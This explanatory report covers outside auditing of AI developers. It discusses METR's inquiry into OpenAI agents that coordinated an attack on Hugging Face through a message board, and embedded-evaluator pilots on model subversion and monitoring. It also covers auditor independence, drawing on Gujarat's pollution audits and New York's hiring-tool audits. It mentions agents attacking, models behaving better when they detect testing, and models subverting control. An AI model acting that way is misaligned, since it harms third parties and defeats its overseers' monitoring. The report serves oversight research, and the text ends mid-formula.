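OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but a misleading statement would put METR's reputation at risk as well as OpenAI's.

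METR says it was aware that its report might make developers less willing to invite investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. That influence is hard to see in the finished text. METR stands by its substantive claims. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but any investigator who needs an invitation to the next incident is likely to feel the same pressure.

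METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at normal prices. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though some of it went to experiments. The total, which excludes the researchers' time, falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a complete audit at their lowest assurance level. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives the same policy for all its risk assessments: no compensation, though companies may supply access and the use of models. A group that had to buy its own computing power would have struggled to do this investigation unless it read far fewer transcripts.

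METR had argued in July for going further. The Decoder reported that it wanted companies to log incidents systematically and the most serious ones to be investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. Investigators would mainly try to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The August team began on the first question by reading the agents' reasoning, but it had little chance of answering the second because the earlier training incidents were out of scope and the main model was unavailable.

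### Why testing the finished model came to seem too late

For years, outside testers mostly examined a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that by default the company gave assessors information and access to models meant for the public or ready for production, with deeper access when a test needed it. This approach makes sense if the main danger is what customers might do with the product, but less so if a model can do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally.

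Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for starting external testing earlier. Companies use models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model could use that time to interfere with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Finally, models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

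The Hugging Face attack fits this argument well. The model most involved was internal and the attack happened during testing, so no examination of a release candidate in the autumn could have prevented it. METR had made a similar case in January 2025, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* put the idea into practice by assessing companies instead of individual models. Participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of when models were released.

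Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. Access alone would not have stopped the July attack. OpenAI's own staff presumably had as much access as any outsider would need, yet the agents were still using their message board five days after the first message. The better argument for embedding outsiders is that they have time set aside to look for problems and no product to ship.

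### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but that evaluators can see this information and report their conclusions with as much of the evidence as possible.

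EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six-member team at Anthropic has workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the team's independence, since a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

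The difference between a right to redact and a veto soon became important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

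Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives the result. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. METR itself warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain too. Readers cannot weigh those interpretations for themselves. They have the opinion of a qualified witness, which is a good deal better than nothing but isn't something another team could reproduce. (Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a related point about the whole arrangement when she said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.)

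Brinsa also describes a smaller discovery that shows the value of seeing private documents. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. The unpublished version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic suspected was too high, though it also thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was literally consistent with the central estimate, so an outsider checking it for false claims would have found nothing wrong.

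The redactions here were much heavier than in METR's 2025 review, and the choice of question probably explains much of the difference. Companies especially want to keep competitors from learning how quickly they are improving their models and by what means. An evaluator who picks such a question can expect to publish a conclusion while showing readers little of the evidence for it.

### OpenAI's pledge and its four pilots

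After Anthropic's September commitment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

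OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Staff and time | Subject | Terms for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risks from Anthropic's models, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
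| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; its monitoring systems | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
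| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

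OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if an assessor has found a flaw in a monitoring system, because publishing at once would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. But the delay needs a fixed end, or the company could use it to block publication indefinitely.

Some of the four pilots are closer to auditing than others. METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire's findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well be useful to OpenAI, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

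None of the pilots matches Altman's pledge as most people would understand it. In its announcement, Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues for interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing"; without them, an assessor sees mainly what someone at the company has thought to provide.

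OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships as it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said the company was opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. These are fair reasons to start with a pilot, but they do not explain why Altman promised more two months earlier. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the choice of evaluators, noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the stronger pledge.

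The terms are still much better than those OpenAI described a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI said that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract required written approval before any publication and classed its own terms as confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not have told readers what it had agreed to. By November 2026, Transluce was publishing its main terms before it started work.

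### What evaluators may say about their own limits

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right to "meta-transparency", meaning that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo will write two reports, one on what training encourages models to do and the other on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

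This right is needed because of the rules about employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish that based on the conversation alone. It has to find independent evidence or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not necessarily what. The rules protect OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but they can also prevent Apollo from publishing true information that only employees have.

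NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who wanted to raise a concern quietly would therefore be exposed to their employer first and might decide to say nothing, and disclosing the terms later would not recover what they would have said.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce will have privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and to selected tests, safety documents and a large number of transcripts. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to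 the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because those models are a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests work well on a released model but badly on a newer internal one, it could publish only the first result. The committee will receive the complete findings, so someone with authority would know about the second result, but the public might be falsely reassured. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but the details are not settled.

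### What a bounded investigation can establish

An investigation can establish that something happened even if the company decides what the investigators examine. OpenAI chose the dates, the questions and the data for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it had no obvious motive to invent 70,000 messages that made it look careless. The finding that its agents coordinated an attack is therefore reliable, as is METR's finding that Anthropic's private estimate was less clear-cut than its public wording.

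Findings that something did not happen are much weaker. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI has promised it access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim, but finding none among the flagged cases would not confirm it, because the monitors could have missed some. Random samples would help, but even if 3,000 transcripts sampled from a million contained no attempts, the full million could still contain about 1,000. The sample would also not cover systems whose transcripts OpenAI had left out.

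These cases also can't show how often serious incidents occur or which company is safest. Companies decide when to invite investigators, and those that do may be more careful than others, or may have had an incident too public to ignore. A company that lets METR in and gets a critical report could look worse than a competitor that lets in no investigators. A fair comparison would require the same questions and similar access at every company, which METR has begun to attempt with volunteer companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

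Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. This would make it easier to see the limits a company sets on the assessment. If OpenAI claimed that its monitors cover all internal use but gave the evaluator access to only two of its monitoring systems, readers could tell which part of the claim had not been checked. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

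OpenAI's pilots will soon give some evidence on the first two conditions. Transluce's six-week pilot runs until about mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four-month pilot until around March. It will take longer to see whether the findings influence OpenAI's decisions, since that depends on how the company responds to unwelcome ones.

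## Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that commissions an audit can usually hire a different auditor next time. The auditor therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks for leniency. Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR takes no fees from the developers it assesses, but it still needs those developers to invite it back.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

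The best-known failure of auditor independence comes from accounting. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after using partnerships to keep large debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it gave an unwelcome opinion. Andersen staff later shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business.

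One scandal can't show that fees cause bad audits, since Andersen may also have been careless or deceived. The evidence from credit rating agencies is somewhat better. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. Those companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

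After Enron, the US Congress set up a body to license, investigate and fine auditors, and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Three former heads of the US financial regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested such a reform.

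### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits a year and report to the state's pollution board. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while properly testing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

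The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
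- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

The colleges' readings supplied the measure of accuracy. If an auditor reported a level $a$ of some pollutant, the college found $b$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, the auditor's error was

$$\Delta=\frac{a-b}{\sigma}$$

The researchers averaged these errors separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

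Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did, according to Duflo and colleagues' research summary. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. Better auditors cannot explain the improvement, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one.

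The new system also reduced factory pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. According to the research summary, pollution fell by 28% and the Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. The bonus probably helped, but the evidence is not experimental. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and factories might find ways around a permanent system.

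### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat design would suit audits of hiring software quite well, because there are many vendors and possible auditors, and a second team can estimate the true selection-rate gap. A central fund could collect a fee from each vendor, assign the auditors and pay another team to repeat a fifth of the tests with fresh CVs. The vendor would have to keep a copy of the version tested, because software can change in ten days.

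Sampling error would limit what a single re-check could prove. In the earlier example, with 1,000 CVs in each group, the margin of error on the gap was 4.4 percentage points. The difference between two such tests has a margin of about 6.2 points, so a re-check could expose an auditor who understated the gap by 10 points but not one who understated it by 3. Over 25 re-checked audits, the margin on the auditor's average error would fall to about 1.2 points, precise enough to base a bonus on.

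If METR judges the risk that a frontier model will sabotage its developer to be very low, nobody can visit ten days later and measure the true risk with an instrument. A second evaluator could study the same evidence, but paying evaluators to agree would reward them for guessing what their colleagues think. In place of $b$, an overseer could secretly plant known cases of misbehaviour among the transcripts an evaluator reads, and see whether the evaluator reports them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that proposes this kind of contract for monitors in general. The planted cases would test whether evaluators were diligent and honest about those cases, but not whether they had judged the overall risk correctly.

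Random assignment is also harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. Only a handful of groups can assess a frontier model, and they specialise, so an interpretability company might be assigned to examine a monitoring system. A fund or a regulator could instead choose the evaluator for its expertise, since the most important thing is that the developer does not choose.

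Another difference is enforcement. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's board had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the plants for some period. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to lead to such penalties. Honest reports on an AI company may change its behavior much less if no authority acts on them.

One weakness of the Gujarat audits was that factories knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls just for that day. Tests of AI models can have a similar weakness, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

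### AEF-1 and the five conditions

By mid-September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations replied with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories set five conditions:

1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on their findings.
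2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to reach the company's board directly. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and within a limited time.
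4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, except where customers' sensitive data is involved.

The signatories want companies to adopt conditions like these as enforceable standards. They give the example of AEF-1, which defines terms for outside evaluations, and list METR's Frontier Risk Report and work by Transluce and SecureBio as early uses of it. With a shared standard, each evaluator doesn't have to negotiate every term alone with a much larger company, and readers can compare an agreement with the standard.

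The conditions deal more fully with how evaluators are paid than with who chooses them. A company that met all five would still pick its own evaluators, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system. Having several evaluators makes it harder to shop for a lenient one, because any of them could publish a dissent, but a company could still leave out the group it expected to be most critical. The exception for intellectual property is also wide, and would probably cover much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research speed.

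Many signatories, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, run organisations that would gain work and funding if companies accepted the conditions. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less obvious commercial reasons to sign. All signed in a personal capacity.

### Grading independence from 0 to 3

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading the independence of AI agent audits from 0 to 3 on three scales, instead of the usual practice of calling an auditor either independent or not. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

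The first scale concerns who controls the auditor. Self-review gets 0, another team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation paid by the auditee gets 2. A grade of 3 requires that someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, and that the auditor has enforceable rights of access.

The evidence scale rates records by who could have tampered with them. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0, logs that its provider could alter get 1, and records that would reveal any later tampering get 2. A 3 requires secure technology that prevents anyone from fabricating the records.

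The remaining scale measures how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, since auditors increasingly use AI models themselves. Suppose the auditee's own checks and an AI auditor each miss a certain kind of fault with probability $p$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The probability that both miss it is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the company and the auditor each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults go undetected. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% go undetected. With a correlation of 1, the auditor misses the same faults as the company and finds nothing new.

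Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than it seems to. If every pair of auditors has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ of them are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are worth 1.8. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes, so even mixing models from different companies may not help much.

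The Hugging Face investigation would get a low grade on this scheme. OpenAI chose the investigators, which probably limits them to a 2 for control. They relied on records that OpenAI supplied, which suggests a 1 for evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did much of the reading, and that part would get a 0 for shared technology unless people redid the important checks. Paying METR from a public fund would therefore not raise the overall grade, although it would remove a real conflict of interest.

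This is the proposal's most useful feature, because debates about independence tend to focus on money. But taking the lowest grade is crude. An audit with grades of 3, 3 and 0 gets the same result as one with three zeros, so readers should see all three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would surface only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on values they assumed, including that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family come from shared causes. They acknowledge that a high grade does not make a badly designed audit useful, and call the result "well-attested irrelevance".

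### Closeness and capture

An auditor can also lose independence by becoming friendly with staff at the company being audited. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and two critics told Krywko that the arrangement could compromise the evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and auditor, described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

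Yet Chiodo also thinks that what auditors need most is access to people. He thinks giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because the auditor can't do anything with them. Events at OpenAI support this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter to the company from 20 Democratic members of Congress. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. An outsider who could talk freely to those employees might have learned of the problem before the attack.

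Chiodo's two positions are compatible, since an auditor can interview staff without sharing an office with them for months. An evaluator could also rotate its embedded staff, or have colleagues who have never met the developer's employees review the evidence and approve the conclusions. These measures take time and sacrifice expertise, because each new person has to learn how the company works. Rotation also doesn't remove the conflict of interest created when a company pays its own auditor. Gujarat limited how long a firm could audit the same factory, but auditors still submitted false reports.

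Gujarat's auditors became much more truthful once their incentives changed. This is slightly reassuring, because some psychologists have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it impossible to stay impartial. But the Gujarat auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, so the experiment provides little evidence about auditors who work alongside a company's staff for months.

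METR criticised Anthropic both before and after its team moved into the company's offices, but it is too early to know whether the same people will be as critical after a year there.

The two critics were just as worried about redaction. Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but ruled out removing a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo said a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

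Chiodo's objection goes too far if it means that evaluators should publish everything, including how to evade a monitoring system. Edwards makes the better argument that a finding can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, and the company decides which description applies. An independent referee who could read the unredacted report and overrule the company would address this problem without making dangerous details public. Letting evaluators disclose that they disagree with a redaction is a weaker remedy, but it needs no new institution.

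Evaluators and developers also had close ties before anyone was embedded. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their own careers. Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic. People who move between these organisations bring knowledge that improves audits, but their friendships may make auditors more lenient. A company may also worry that its own employees will be too loyal to the evaluators.

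### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

The Wall Street Journal first reported, at the start of October 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety. According to a summary of the Journal's report, they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

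Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not give Fortune its specific reasons. It described a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its information policies, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

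In a letter published on 8 October, Korbak and colleagues deny having leaked information to The Information, a news site, about a new model that would be harder to monitor. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove the access but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

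OpenAI answered the next day. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes its statement that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. It also praised their contributions and willingness to challenge ideas.

Later reports shifted attention from METR to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped it investigate the Hugging Face attack while he was at Redwood Research. Constantin recounts that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers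 say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also for ordinary privacy, and the deleted messages could have cleared someone as well as incriminated them. If the researchers did pass on model designs without permission, most companies would have dismissed them. But OpenAI has not said publicly what they shared, or which rule they broke by sharing it. The members of Congress asked OpenAI to explain this by 13 November, and to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

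The dismissals matter for auditing even if OpenAI was right. An employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong cannot know which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may say as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help OpenAI by making real breaches easier to prove.

Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. Instead, the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, though with narrower access than Altman had promised. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would not have helped the three researchers, because the conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them.

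## Audits required by law or promised to governments

The outside assessors at OpenAI had no legal right to the access that Sam Altman had promised. Some governments now require outside audits, and others have obtained promises of them. Employers in New York City and large online platforms in the EU have published audits long enough for outsiders to judge the results. The rules for developers of frontier AI are newer and have mostly not been put into practice.

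| Rule or promise | Whom it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring software | In force since July 2023, with dozens of published audits |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms and search engines | Yearly audits, with the first reports published in late 2024 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general models | In force, but only the voluntary code calls for outside evaluation |
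| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The largest frontier developers | Audit duty begins in January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Mainly the auditors themselves | Signed in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

### The impact ratio in New York

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

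The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If $r_g$ is the selection rate of group $g$, its impact ratio is

$$\frac{r_g}{\max_h r_h}$$

where the denominator is the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. This is below 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American regulators use to decide which hiring disparities deserve a closer look.

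Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The drafters hoped that publishing the results would discourage the use of biased tools, because applicants could avoid them and employers would want to look fair.

The ratio should be read as cautiously as the selection-rate gap. With 100 applicants of each sex, the 10-point gap in the example has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a ratio of 0.67 could be due to chance. With 10,000 of each, rates of 30% and 25.5% would give a ratio of 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the difference is almost certainly real. The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. A 10-point gap gives 0.67 when the rates are 20% and 30%, but 0.89 when they are 80% and 90%.

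Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss a large disparity among the top scorers. If 52% of men and 48% of women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But an employer might interview only the top 5%, which could include 7% of the men and 3% of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

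### What employers posted

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers were responding to the law a few months after it took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

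The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have posted an audit where the students could not find it, or sent notices only to people who applied. An employer can also decide that the law does not cover its software, since it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many do not, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

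When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. A year later, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described more employers giving up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly people made the hiring decisions instead, and nobody is required to audit those decisions.

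An employer with an unfavourable audit has a good reason to keep it private. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and publishing a ratio of 0.6 might prompt one. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unpublished ones.

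### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because each audit contains many ratios. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and scattered at random, about half of reports that size will contain at least one. Some of the low ratios must also come from small groups, in which a few decisions can change the rate a lot. The law lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which reduces this problem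 but often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

Missing data is a bigger difficulty. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Let $a$ be the number of known applicants in a group, $s$ the number of them selected, and $x$ the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

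$$\frac{s}{a+x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

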